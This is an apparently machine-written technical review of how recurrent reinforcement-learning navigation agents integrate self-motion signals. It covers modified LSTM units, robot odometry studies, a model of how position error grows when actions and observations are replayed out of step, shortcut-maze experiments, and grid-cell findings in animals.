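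*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* tested whether common networks can learn to use self-motion to keep track of landmark positions. A simulated robot moved at random and observed landmarks, each with a position and a label. At every step, the network received the robot's exact movement since the last step. At the end, the network had to recall the labels and give all the landmarks' positions relative to the robot's final pose. LSTMs, GRUs and two newer sequence models recalled the labels well but made large errors in the positions. The LSTM's errors were greatest for the landmarks it had seen earliest.

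Those networks had a perfect self-motion signal and still used it poorly. The researchers' remedy was to change how an LSTM computes the new content for its memory:

$$s_t = W_s x_t + b_s, \qquad g_t = \tanh\big(s_t\odot(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)\big)$$

Here x_t is the current input, including the movement, g_t is the proposed new content, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. An ordinary LSTM uses the same expression without s_t, so here it only adds the input to what comes from memory. With s_t, the movement can scale the remembered part or reverse its sign. An LSTM's gates also multiply its memory, but only by values between 0 and 1. The modified networks had low position errors even for the earliest landmarks.

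The researchers then trained policies for a simulated robot with a depth camera. The policy received linear and angular velocity, the previous action, the direction of gravity and the goal's current position relative to the robot. Because the goal's position was given, the network had to integrate its movement only to keep track of its surroundings, not to find the goal. Across 4,800 test episodes, the policy with an ordinary LSTM succeeded 63.5% of the time and the one with the modified LSTM succeeded 76.5% of the time.

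Most of that difference came from environments with stairs, which often block the robot's view. The success rate there rose from 33.1% to 79.3%. In mazes it rose from 70.3% to 75.9%, and among randomly placed pillars it fell slightly, from 78.2% to 76.7%. In one example, a robot using the ordinary LSTM policy steered into a pit it had seen earlier but could no longer see. With a policy that used a further refined version of the new unit, the robot avoided such pits, even when backing up.

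The comparison changed the recurrent unit but kept the inputs the same, so it measures how well each network used its inputs. Measuring how much the velocity and previous-action inputs contribute would require training or testing the same policies without them.

### A robot that compares its movement with its sensors

Janny and colleagues corrupted individual signals. Their wheeled robot has a camera, a ring of depth readings and two position estimates, one from counting wheel turns (wheel odometry) and one from matching laser readings to its surroundings. Both estimates give position and velocity relative to the start of the episode. The network also receives its previous action, a command for forward and turning speed. Something outside the network does the path integration, as with the blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues, although real wheel odometry drifts.

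The researchers trained the agent in a simulator that reproduced how the real robot speeds up, slows down and overshoots. In four runs of 20 episodes each on the real robot, the agent stopped within 1 m of the goal 92.5% of the time. An agent trained in a simulator where every speed command took effect instantly did so in only 10% of its episodes on the real robot.

To find out what the first agent relied on, Janny and colleagues tested it in simulation, either adding noise to the odometry or changing how the robot responded to commands, for example by making it slower to reach the requested speed. To compare these changes in response, they ran 1,000 five-second command sequences in the normal and altered simulators and measured the average distance between the resulting paths.

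Noise in the odometry reduced success the most. For the agent trained with realistic movement, changes in response time and damping had almost as large an effect. Janny and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the network predicts where its commands will take it and corrects the prediction using its sensors. The sensitivity to odometry is strong evidence that the agent uses that signal. The evidence for prediction is weaker, because a robot that responds slowly is also harder to steer. An agent could fail in the altered simulator because it brakes too late, even if it never predicts its own position.

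They also looked for such predictions in the hidden state. A linear decoder used a single hidden state to estimate the robot's position at each of the next 20 steps, or about six seconds. Its average error was 0.77 m, and the robot can travel up to 1 m per second. Another decoder, which also received the goal and the action taken just before the predicted moment, had an error of 0.44 m. The robot had not yet taken that action when the network produced the hidden state, so this decoder had information that the network lacked. The network receives the robot's current velocity as an input, so a forecast that assumes constant velocity would be a useful baseline for both decoders.

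#### Which inputs matter most

Janny and colleagues then replaced each input in turn with data from other scenes and calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for the agent's success among its inputs. Odometry and the depth readings received most of the credit, while the camera image, the laser-based position and the previous action received much less. The previous action probably received little because odometry already measures how the robot moved in response to the command. Previous actions could still matter to an agent without odometry.

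An input with a low share of the credit can still cause failures when it is wrong. On the real robot, replacing the laser-based position with one computed from camera images reduced success from 100% to 42.9% over 14 episodes. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to imprecise stopping. They conclude that the agent relies heavily on localisation for the last few metres, and that training on reward does not by itself teach it to localise from images.

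The robot's memory seems to do something other than store its position. When the researchers erased the hidden state every three seconds and redefined the goal relative to the robot's new starting point, the robot still succeeded 75% of the time, but it tended to get stuck because it forgot where it had already been. Erasing the hidden state every 30 seconds raised success to 85%. The normal setting, which erases it once, within 2 m of the goal, gave 100%. Without that final erasure, success fell to 40%, so what the hidden state had accumulated by then made stopping less reliable. The published description gives 14 episodes per condition, but success rates of 75% and 85% are impossible with 14 episodes and possible with 20. If the conditions used different sets of episodes, the true effect of erasing the memory may be smaller than these figures suggest.

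### When reliance on movement should be strong

How much an agent that can see needs path integration depends on how far it travels between informative views. Suppose each metre of travel adds an independent random error of 5 cm, so that the typical error after n metres is 5√n cm. If a recognisable view locates the agent to within 20 cm, path integration from an exact starting point is more accurate for the first 16 m. If the wheels slip and each metre adds 20 cm, the advantage lasts only 1 m. The results from large foraging arenas and from stairs that block the view fit this pattern. The depth-camera agents of Wijmans and colleagues, which stored less of the layout than one might expect, may rarely have been far from the next useful view.

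An agent should rely on self-motion signals for longer when its views are ambiguous, because even a rough position estimate from them can rule out a similar-looking place on the other side of the building. The maze agent in Jin and Liu's *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* sees a patch of 3 × 3 cells, and few such patches are unique, so any accurate position code in its memory would have to draw on its earlier path.

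Reliable actuators matter most when the previous action is the agent's only self-motion signal. If a robot slips or accelerates slowly, its measured velocity indicates its motion better than the previous action does, and a well-trained network should give velocity more weight. But a network learns how much to rely on each signal from its training environment, and may not adjust when conditions change. Janny and colleagues' agent trained with instantaneous movement failed in nine episodes out of ten on the real robot, even though it received wheel odometry.

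## What happens to the position estimate when observations and actions do not match?

A network's inputs are its only link to the agent's body. If a replay supplies all the recorded inputs, the network repeats its earlier computation exactly. So if an agent's position becomes harder to decode when researchers feed it recorded observations, the loss of accuracy must come from a difference between the recording and the replay. It does not show that the agent can track its position only while it moves its own body.

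### Why an exact replay changes nothing

The agent's hidden state follows the recurrence h_t = F(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}). Let h̃_t be the hidden state during a full replay with the same weights, the same initial hidden state and no internal noise. The two runs start with h̃_0 = h_0. If they agree at step t−1, they also agree at step t:

$$\tilde h_t = F(\tilde h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}) = F(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}) = h_t$$

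By induction, the hidden states in the replay and the original run agree at every step. A decoder that receives the same hidden state returns the same position, so its accuracy cannot fall. This holds for any F, including that of an untrained network. A full replay is therefore no evidence for or against path integration, although it is a good check that the recording is complete.

The initial hidden state must include everything the network carries from one step to the next. An LSTM carries two vectors per layer, its output and its memory cell, so the blind agent of Wijmans and colleagues, with three layers of 512 units, carries 3,072 numbers. Restoring only the outputs would start the replay from a different state. If the network has internal noise, the replay must also use the same random numbers.

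The argument even covers some partial replays, in which the previous-action input comes from the agent's current choices. If the agent always takes its most probable action, and the replay uses the agent's own recording and initial state, its first choice matches the recorded one. The next previous-action input therefore matches too, and so does every later one. An agent that samples its actions can diverge from the recording by chance. If it has a 95% probability of choosing the recorded action at each step, it has only a 36% chance of matching the recording for twenty steps.

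### What can differ between the recording and the replay

#### The initial state

If a replay starts partway through an episode with a hidden state of zeros, the network lacks whatever it had stored by then. This problem is well known among researchers who train recurrent agents on stored experience. Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied how out-of-date hidden states affect such training in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) describes two common remedies. One is to store the hidden state with the data. The other, called burn-in, is to run the network on some earlier inputs before the part of interest. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) uses 160 steps for a similar purpose.

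Burn-in works if recent inputs contain everything needed to reconstruct the hidden state. A pure path integrator's state also depends on the sum of all its earlier movements. If its position estimate starts with a 1 m error, burn-in of any length will leave that error in place unless the agent observes something that reveals its location.

#### The weights

Another agent, or an earlier version of the same one, computes different hidden states from the same inputs. According to *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022), stored hidden states are somewhat out of date as soon as the network has trained on one small batch of data. The agent in that paper can recompute them before each pass through the data.

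A decoder can fail on another network even if that network tracks position equally well. Swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, but a decoder with fixed weights then reads each unit's value as the other's. Each network therefore needs its own decoder. If a new decoder still does worse, as with the untrained network that Wijmans and colleagues moved along their trained agent's path, the two networks store different information.

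#### The path

When a researcher prescribes the trajectory, the imposed actions match the observations, so an ideal integrator would track the agent's position along any such path. But a trained network has learned only from the kinds of path its own policy produces. An agent that usually follows walls, for example, may integrate poorly when the researcher steers it through the middle of a hall.

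Wijmans and colleagues' test of shortened memory had this problem too. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that unfamiliar observations could lastingly damage an agent's hidden state, because the hidden state accumulates the agent's entire history. For a path integrator, this would mean that one unfamiliar stretch could make the position estimate inaccurate long after the agent had returned to familiar ground. Liu and Borisyuk, who imposed paths on their agents, caution that controlling what an agent receives can weaken or hide some encodings.

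#### The decoder's training data

Sometimes the decoder fails even though the hidden state is as good as before. Suppose an agent always walks down a corridor at 0.25 m per step, and its hidden state counts the steps since the start. A decoder can learn to multiply the count by 0.25, and it will be right in every such run. If the researcher then imposes a path with five one-step pauses, the same decoder puts the agent 1.25 m too far ahead. The decoder was right earlier because the agent moved 0.25 m at every step, so its error now does not show that the network has stopped tracking position.

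#### The movement input

The remaining possibility applies only to agents with a self-motion input. Recordings often contain the observations but not the actions, so the researcher must supply something else as the previous-action input. In a partial replay, this input is the agent's current choices. These may differ from the actions taken during the recording because the agent samples its actions, because another agent made the recording, or because training has since changed the policy.

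Filling the action input with zeros does not necessarily avoid the problem. For example, the agents in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) receive zero as the previous action at the start of an episode, before any action has occurred. A network trained this way might respond to a long run of zeros as if the episode kept restarting.

### How the error grows

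A simple, idealised model shows how false actions affect a position estimate. It assumes that the network adds up movements perfectly and corrects its estimate by a fixed proportion at each step.

At step t, let p_t be the position of the body in the recording and x_t the network's estimate. The recorded body then moves by m_t. The action fed back to the network would normally produce a movement u_t. The network adds u_t to its estimate, then moves the result a fraction K of the way towards the position that the next observation indicates:

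$$x_{t+1} = (1-K)(x_t + u_t) + K\,p_{t+1}$$

The correction strength K runs from 0, for a network that ignores its surroundings, to 1, for a network that takes its position entirely from the current observation. The model assumes that the observation indicates the recorded position exactly. With e_t = p_t − x_t for the error and d_t = m_t − u_t for the mismatch in movement, subtracting the estimate from p_{t+1} = p_t + m_t gives:

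$$e_{t+1} = (1-K)(e_t + d_t)$$

Without correction, K is 0 and the mismatches simply add up. If K is above 0 and the mismatch has a constant value d, the error stops growing once each correction removes as much as the next mismatch adds. Setting e_{t+1} = e_t = e gives:

$$e = \frac{(1-K)\,d}{K}$$

For example, suppose the recorded body moves 0.25 m forward on each of 20 steps, but the agent chooses "forward" on only 12 of them and "no movement" on the other 8. The body has moved 5 m, but the fed-back actions add up to only 3 m, so if a network relies on those actions alone, its position estimate is off by 2 m.

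The mismatch averages 0.1 m per step (2 m over 20 steps). The table shows how the error depends on the strength of the correction, assuming a constant mismatch.

| K | Error after 20 steps | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 m | Grows without limit |
| 0.05 | 1.2 m | 1.9 m |
| 0.2 | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.5 | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even moderate visual correction greatly reduces the error in the position estimate, so an agent that can see may show only a small loss in a partial replay even though it uses its previous actions at every step. With weak correction, the error takes much longer to level off, so a short replay would underestimate it.

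The timing of the false actions also affects the error. The mismatch is 0.25 m on eight steps and zero on the rest. With K = 0.2, the error settles between about 0.3 and 0.5 m if the eight steps are spread evenly. If all eight come at the end, the final error is 0.83 m. If they all come at the start, the network has twelve steps to recover, and the final error is 0.06 m. Without correction, the final error is 2 m in all three cases.

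#### What sets the correction strength

The usual way to choose K is the Kalman filter, which weights each source of information by its reliability. If the predicted position has a variance of P and the position from the view has a variance of R, then:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

If a prediction has a typical error of 10 cm and a view has a typical error of 20 cm, K is 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2. *Continuous Bump Attractor Networks Require Explicit Error Coding for Gain Recalibration* (Secer, Knierim and Cowan, 2024) derives a similar rule for a neural network that stores position as a bump of activity on a ring. Velocity input shifts the bump, and landmark input pulls it towards the true position. Secer and colleagues reduced the network to a single equation for the bump's location and found that its computation resembles a Kalman filter.

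A trained agent would have learned how strongly to correct its position estimate from episodes in which its actions matched its movements. In a partial replay, the actions are much less reliable than in training, so a stronger correction would be better. Unless the network can detect the change, it will rely on the false actions as much as it relied on accurate ones in training.

#### Recovery from a wrong start

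By the same equation, if every later movement input is correct, an initial error e_0 shrinks to (1−K)^n e_0 after n steps. At K = 0.2, an error of 1 m falls to 11 cm in ten steps. At K = 0.01, 20 cm remains after 160 steps. With no correction, the full metre remains. Burn-in can therefore remove the effect of a wrong initial state when the agent often recognises places, but it may not help the same agent in the dark.

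### Wrong turns and false collisions

If the eight mismatched choices are left turns of 10° instead of pauses, the network's heading estimate ends up wrong by 80°. When all the turns come before the twelve forward steps, the network without correction places the agent at about (0.5, 3.0), while the recorded body has gone straight to (5, 0). The position error is 5.4 m, compared with 2 m when the eight choices are pauses. If the turns come last, the position error is still 2 m, but the wrong heading will affect every later step.

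A heading error keeps causing position errors after the actions match again. If the heading is wrong by φ, each forward step of length s adds a mismatch of 2s sin(φ/2). For steps of 0.25 m and a heading error of 80°, this is 0.32 m per step. A network that corrects its position with K = 0.2 but never corrects its heading would settle at a position error of about 1.3 m, even if every new action were the recorded one. After a single missed 10° turn, the position error would settle at about 0.17 m. A landmark that also corrects the heading removes the source of the error.

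As with the blind agent, a recorded turn can look like a collision if the previous-action input is "forward". A network that assumes the forward step succeeded moves its position estimate 0.25 m too far. If it instead infers a collision, it avoids this error by leaving the estimate unchanged, but it may store an obstacle that does not exist and may still miss the turn.

A false collision, in which the network treats a completed step as blocked, makes the position estimate less accurate. In the 20-step example, suppose the network also treats 3 of the 12 correct forward steps as blocked, perhaps because a wrong heading leads it to expect a different change in the view. The total distance it counts falls from 3 m to 2.25 m. The average mismatch rises to about 0.14 m per step, and with K = 0.2 the error settles near 0.55 m.

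The original blind agent should not have these position errors, because its GPS+Compass sensor provides its integrated position as an input. A replay of its observations includes those readings, so its current position remains available whatever actions it chooses, and K can be 1 in the model. False previous actions could still corrupt its memory of obstacles if it relies on previous actions to detect collisions.

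### Recorded position and implied position

In the example without correction, a decoder scored against the body's true path would show an error of 2 m. Yet the hidden state would contain the sum of the fed-back actions without any error. Two positions are involved:

$$p^{\text{rec}}_n = p_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} m_t, \qquad p^{\text{imp}}_n = p_0 + \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} u_t$$

The recorded position is where the body was when it made the observation. The implied position is where the body would have been if it had carried out the fed-back actions from the same start. After 20 steps, the recorded position is 5 m and the implied position is 3 m. A network that only integrates its actions encodes the implied position exactly, so its error is 2 m when measured against the recorded position and zero when measured against the implied position.

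In normal operation, the two positions are the same as long as the body carries out the commanded actions. They are also the same in a prescribed trajectory if the previous-action input contains the imposed actions. They can differ in a partial replay, though not in Liu and Borisyuk's network, which has no self-motion input.

In Burak and Fiete's grid cell model, the network's position estimate can be precise but wrong. They predict that artificially stimulating some of the neurons that signal the direction of movement would lastingly shift the whole pattern of activity without changing the relations between the neurons. The network can repair a distorted pattern, but it cannot distinguish a false movement signal from a true one.

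The mismatch also affects maps of individual units. If a grid-like unit becomes active every 0.5 m of estimated travel, and the fed-back actions consistently register 60% of the recorded movement, the unit's peaks are 0.83 m apart when plotted against the recorded position. Burak and Fiete similarly attribute stretched grids in animals to a weaker response to velocity in one direction. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (2021), a review, also attributes distorted grid maps to changes in how external signals drive an unchanged set of internal states. If the mismatch varies from run to run, the peaks fall in different places and the average map blurs, even though the unit's activity fits the implied position at every moment.

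With correction, the estimate generally matches neither position. At K = 0.2, the network in the example places the agent at about 4.6 m, which is 0.4 m short of the recorded position and 1.6 m beyond the implied one. A network that combines its inputs systematically can produce an intermediate estimate like this.

### Where real networks may depart from the model

The constant K is probably the least realistic part of the model. Harootonian, Ekstrom and Wilson (2022) concluded in *Combination and competition between path integration and landmark navigation* that people combine path integration and landmarks when the two disagree slightly, but let them compete when the disagreement is large. An artificial network might do the same, and a small change in conditions could then have a large effect on its position estimate.

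Suppose a network corrects its position estimate by a fraction K = 0.2 of the difference between the position implied by the view and its own prediction, but ignores the view when that difference exceeds 0.3 m. With a steady mismatch of 0.1 m per step, the difference reaches 0.34 m at the fifth step. The network then stops correcting, and its error after 20 steps is about 1.8 m instead of 0.4 m. If the network instead adopted the position from the view when the difference exceeded 0.3 m, its error would return to zero.

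Correction may also be intermittent. In the model from *Dynamic self-organized error-correction of grid cells by border cells* (2018), neurons that respond to the edges of an environment reset the grid pattern when the animal reaches a boundary. Between boundaries, the error can grow uncorrected. If a network accumulates 0.1 m of error per step and removes 90% of the total at every tenth step, its error eventually rises from 0.11 m to 1.11 m in each cycle. The measured accuracy would then depend on when in the cycle the researcher measured it.

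Secer and colleagues show that the gain of their ring network, the amount by which the bump moves for a given velocity, can vary around the ring. In their account, the network's dynamics correct the bump's location automatically, but correcting the gain requires a signal that represents the error and changes in the connections. Most tests of artificial agents keep the weights fixed, which rules out this kind of learning. An agent's hidden state might still let it respond differently to its previous actions after repeated mismatches, if it met similar conditions in training.

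A network may also hold more than one position estimate. Laptev and Burgess (2019), in *Neural Dynamics Indicate Parallel Integration of Environmental and Self-Motion Information*, modelled two connected attractor networks, one driven by the environment and the other by self-motion. Suppose an agent's hidden state contains two such estimates, A and B, with little influence on each other. A linear decoder could then combine them as:

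$$\hat p = wA + (1-w)B$$

During normal runs, A and B are equal, so every value of w gives the right answer on the training data. In the 20-step replay, A is 5 m and B is 3 m. A decoder with w = 0.5 returns 4 m, a position that neither part of the network represents. Another decoder that is equally accurate on the training data could return 5 m or 3 m. The size of the loss in the replay therefore depends on w, which the training data do not determine.

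A large conflict between observations and actions might change the agent's internal map rather than cause an error in position. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, a review of research on the brain, lists selecting or reorganising spatial representations as a separate operation from updating and correcting them. If an artificial network switched maps, a decoder trained on the old map could give meaningless positions even though the new map was accurate.

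Finally, the mismatch depends on the error in the position estimate, because the agent chooses its actions from the same hidden state that contains the estimate. Suppose the recorded body walks 5 m to a goal and then waits there. The replayed agent's estimate is only 3 m, so it keeps choosing "forward". After eight more choices, its estimate reaches 5 m, and a decoder tested only then would find no error.

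## What have experiments with replayed or prescribed trajectories found?

The best-known experiment that controlled a trained navigation agent's path is Liu and Borisyuk's study of shortcuts. Its network has no velocity or previous-action input that could contradict its visual input. Liu and Borisyuk still noticed that controlling an agent's experience can weaken its representations, and a reader could easily mistake this weakening for a failure of path integration.

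### The shortcut maze

The maze is a square 300 units wide. An invisible goal lies in the top-right corner, at the end of a corridor that runs along the top edge behind a long wall. The agent starts somewhere below the corridor and can always enter it by a long route. In some episodes it can also take a shortcut through a gap. When the shortcut is closed, a pink wall fills the gap. Every other wall is white, so the pink wall is the main landmark, and opening the shortcut removes it.

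Liu and Borisyuk trained each agent with a fixed probability p of finding the shortcut open, and p ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 across agents. They based this design on a finding that people from Padua, which has irregular streets, took shortcuts more often in a maze test than people from Salt Lake City, which has a street grid.

At each step, the agent measures the distance and colour of the wall along 12 lines of sight. Each line supplies one number for distance and two for colour, or 36 numbers in all. The agent can turn left or right by 0.2 radians (about 11°), move forward 10 units or stay still. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal within 200 steps. Its memory is a layer of 64 gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM.

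Liu and Borisyuk froze copies of each network at 36 points in training and ran every copy from the same 50 starting positions, with the shortcut open and again with it closed. By the end of training, agents with p = 0.1 took an open shortcut about half the time, and agents with p of 0.3 or more took it almost every time.

### Position maps and route separation

To study position, Liu and Borisyuk mapped the average activity of each unit across the maze and measured how much it varied within small patches of the map. A smooth map means the unit responds consistently to location. The maps became smoother early in training, then stopped improving while many agents were still learning to use the shortcut. This measure describes single units, and Liu and Borisyuk did not train a position decoder.

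A second measure used the whole hidden state. Liu and Borisyuk took the steps that an agent spent below the corridor and divided them into two groups, according to whether the agent went on to use the shortcut or the long route in that episode. They matched each hidden state in the smaller group with a different one in the larger group, choosing the pairs that made the total distance as small as possible. The separation score is:

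$$W = \frac{1}{N D}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\|u_i - v_j\|$$

Here u_i and v_j are hidden states from the two groups, N is the number of pairs, and D is the largest distance between any two hidden states. A score near zero means the network's hidden states are much the same before either route. The score rose throughout training, and agents with higher scores used the shortcut more. Liu and Borisyuk interpret this as evidence that the hidden state contains the agent's intended route as well as its present location.

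A change in behaviour could also raise the score. Early in training, an agent sometimes ignores an open shortcut, so both groups contain episodes with the shortcut open. A skilled agent rarely takes the long route unless the shortcut is closed, and in those episodes it can see the pink wall. The two groups then differ in what the agent saw, so the score could rise even if the network still responds to any given view in the same way.

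Fixing the starting positions does not solve this problem. In *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2023) recorded agents searching for a hidden platform. Every agent started from the same 216 points but followed its own policy. Some headed straight for the platform and others went round in circles, so they soon had very different views.

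### Imposing one agent's actions on the others

In the shortcut study, Liu and Borisyuk added two controls. The first used only episodes with the shortcut open, in which no agent ever sees the pink wall. The second also kept the shortcut open, but used prescribed trajectories. All the agents had to repeat the actions of one agent that took the shortcut about 60% of the time, so the trajectories included both routes.

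The maze is deterministic, so the same actions from the same start produce the same views. Every network therefore received identical observations, and any difference between two networks had to come from the networks themselves.

The separation of the routes still grew with training under both controls, but the differences between agents trained with different values of p shrank or disappeared. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that improved behaviour explains part of the original increase, but that the networks also learned to distinguish the routes better. The score for agents with p = 0.8 supports this, since it kept rising after their use of the shortcut levelled off at about 90%.

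The score less clearly measures a plan in the prescribed runs, because only the agent that supplied the actions had chosen its routes. In roughly 40% of the episodes, the imposed actions led the body past an open shortcut, which a fully trained agent with p = 0.8 would rarely do. If such an agent's hidden state contained only its own preferred route, it would represent the shortcut in both groups, and the separation would be small. The result shows that the networks came to respond more differently to the two sets of views. They may have encoded an expectation about the route, or simpler things such as heading and recent path.

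### Why a controlled run can weaken an encoding

Liu and Borisyuk warn that "controlling stimuli can diminish the strength of representations" and that researchers could miss some encodings altogether. They recommend also studying representations under the agent's own policy, because the representations developed as part of that policy during training.

This warning is not evidence that path integration failed. The simulator moved the body according to the imposed actions, so the views always matched the movement. The published result for these runs is how well the routes were separated, and that separation can fall while position remains just as easy to decode. When an agent's own recorded actions are imposed on it, the loss of control cannot by itself change its hidden states, because an exact replay of its views from the same initial state reproduces them. Any weakening must come from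 a difference between an agent's usual runs and the imposed ones, and several differences could explain it.

Part of the original separation may have reflected what the agents saw, in which case the lower score from the control is the better estimate. The missing landmark could also have lowered the score, because units that encode the pink wall have little to respond to when the wall is never there. Liu and Borisyuk found that units sensitive to the landmark still contributed more than other units to route separation when the shortcut was open, so these units may respond to more than the wall.

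Another possibility is that the path is unfamiliar. An agent that always takes an open shortcut has little experience of walking past one, so its network may respond less consistently on such a path.

The network could also have learned to predict its own next movement, because the policy computes the probability of each action from the hidden state. An imposed action would then sometimes contradict the prediction. This would be the closest this network could come to an action conflict, although the next view would usually show how the body had moved. The experiment does not test whether the network makes such predictions.

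Finally, the score depends on the number of steps in each group. Suppose each hidden state is a single number, the smaller group contains 0 and 10, and the other group contains 4 and 6. The best pairs are 4 apart on average, and D is 10, so the score is 0.4. If the second group also contained 1 and 9, the best pairs would be only 1 apart and the score would be 0.1, even though the original states were unchanged. A skilled agent following its own policy with the shortcut open produces few long-route steps and many shortcut steps, whereas the prescribed runs contain a more even mixture, so scores from the two kinds of run are not directly comparable. The score also falls if unfamiliar views spread the hidden states out and increase D.

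### Replaying stored experience during training

Reinforcement-learning researchers replay recordings for a different purpose, to train a network several times on the same experience. In 2019, Kapturowski and colleagues built R2D2, an agent trained this way, which exceeded human-level performance in 52 of 57 Atari games. They studied stored hidden states that had become stale because the network's weights had changed since the recording.

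R2D2 trained on sequences of 80 steps, each preceded by 40 steps of burn-in. According to *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, the stored data include the hidden state from the start of the burn-in, so the network need not start from zeros.

These choices would have different effects on a network that tracks the agent's position. Suppose the agent has walked 6 m in a straight line by the time the training sequence begins, the last 2 m during the burn-in. Suppose also that the network integrates perfectly, has no landmarks, and represents the agent's starting point by a hidden state of zeros.

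| How the replay begins | Position error when the training sequence begins |
|---|---|
| Zeros, no burn-in | 6 m |
| Zeros, then burn-in | 4 m |
| Stored state, same weights | 0 |
| Stored state, newer weights | Depends on how much the network's position code has changed |

Burn-in from a zero hidden state recovers only the distance walked during the burn-in, and a longer burn-in takes more compute. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* notes that a short burn-in produces atypical hidden states, while a long one makes the network process many images that contribute no updates. R2D2 used a third of the images in each sequence for burn-in. The 2023 convergence analysis used a much longer burn-in with shorter training sequences, and reports good performance with only one copy of the agent collecting experience.

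Later work suggests that stale information often does little harm to training. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* adjusted the stored hidden states to suit the current training objective and found little difference from leaving them stale. In the 2025 study of slow training, researchers stored image encodings from a network that kept changing, and the outdated encodings reduced performance on Atari games only slightly.

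These studies measured how well agents learned or played. An agent could score just as well with a somewhat wrong position estimate, or in a game that does not require one. The results therefore do not show that stale states leave the position code intact.

They also do not test false movement signals. The R2D2 method stores each sequence's actions along with its observations, so a network that needs its previous action can receive the recorded one. The network in *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization*, for example, takes its last action and reward as inputs. Training on such data is closest to a full replay with a different initial state or different weights. Those differences can explain worse performance even when the recorded actions and observations match.

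### Training with and without feedback

During a replay, the agent's choices also do not affect its next observation. Control theorists call a system open-loop when its outputs do not affect its later inputs, and closed-loop when they do. In *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, Ger and Barak (2025) trained identical recurrent networks in open-loop and closed-loop settings and compared how they learned.

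The task was to bring a mass on a line to rest at a target. The network received the mass's position x but not its velocity v, and its output u changed the velocity:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t$$

Position alone is not enough to solve this task. Suppose the controller uses the rule u = −k₁x − k₂v, with the target at zero. When the mass oscillates around the target, each step multiplies the size of the oscillation by:

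$$\sqrt{1 + k_1 - k_2}$$

With k₁ at 0.04, the oscillation grows 2.7-fold over 50 steps if the controller ignores velocity, but shrinks to about 7% of its original size if k₂ is 0.14. The network therefore has to infer the velocity from successive positions.

In the closed-loop version, the network learned by controlling the mass. It first learned to push against the mass's current position, which produced growing oscillations. Its progress then stalled until it developed an internal estimate of velocity, after which the system became stable and the network refined its control. The network also learned in stages on a harder task, tracking a target that moved at several frequencies at once, and it started with the slowest frequency.

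In the open-loop version, the network received random positions and learned to imitate the outputs of another network that could already do the task. Its imitation improved, but when Ger and Barak tested it on the real task during training, its performance worsened sharply before recovering. Its imitation error fell roughly tenfold, while its error in controlling the mass fell about ten-thousandfold. Small imitation errors mattered much more once each output affected the next input.

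These results suggest that feedback during training influences when and how a network learns to infer its own motion. They do not show what happens when a trained agent receives a recording, because Ger and Barak changed how the networks learned, whereas a replay leaves the weights fixed. The networks also received their position as input and had to work out their velocity, which is the reverse of path integration.

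### Position decoding under partial replay

A limited search of preprints found no direct measurement of position decoding under partial replay, though one may exist.

The most closely related position decoders were trained on data from agents that chose their own actions. Wijmans and colleagues trained a three-layer decoder on recordings of their blind agent and found that it could work in buildings new to both the agent and the decoder. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders on the first 75% of each episode and tested whether they still worked on the rest. Neither test separates the agent's actions from its observations.

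Wijmans and colleagues moved an untrained network along their trained agent's path. This network had different weights, but its inputs still matched the movement. Janny and colleagues created conflicts between inputs and movement by swapping in inputs from other scenes, but they measured the effect on their robot's success rather than on its decoded position.

None of these experiments measured how much a network's position estimate relies on its previous actions or how strongly its views correct that estimate, so the size of the error in a trained agent is still unknown.

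## What do animals show when self-motion and sensation disagree?

Researchers have rarely given a trained agent movement signals that contradict its observations, but neuroscientists have done this to animals in several ways. They carry rats instead of letting them walk, change how fast a virtual corridor moves past a running mouse, and make mice find their way home in the dark. Meanwhile, they record neurons that encode position and compare the neurons' activity with the animal's true movement.

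A conflict can affect the code in at least three ways, and each would produce a different decoding result. The table assumes that the decoder was trained before the conflict and that the animal then walks 1 m.

| Effect on the code | Decoded position | Decoded length of the 1 m walk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Unrelated to the true position | Unrelated to the true length |
| Shift by 0.3 m | Wrong by 0.3 m throughout | 1 m |
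| Gain recalibrated from 1 to 1.2 | Error grows by 0.2 m per metre | 1.2 m |

### Carrying the animal

In passive transport, the experimenter moves the animal. The animal can still see its surroundings go by and feel its body accelerate, but it lacks the motor commands and muscle signals of walking. In *Passive Transport Disrupts Grid Signals in the Parahippocampal Cortex*, Winter, Mehlman and colleagues (2015) moved rats in a clear cart and found that grid cells lost their grid pattern, while head-direction cells largely kept their normal characteristics. This is what one would expect if the rats still had a heading signal but no usable distance signal.

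Winter and colleagues suggest that the missing signal comes from theta, a 6–10 Hz rhythm in the brain's electrical activity. In the cart, theta had the power and frequency typical of slow walking, but its rhythmicity no longer varied with speed. Kropff and colleagues later found that theta frequency depends on positive acceleration and not on speed, which makes it unsuitable for computing displacement and counts against this mechanism. Their finding does not explain why the grid pattern was lost.

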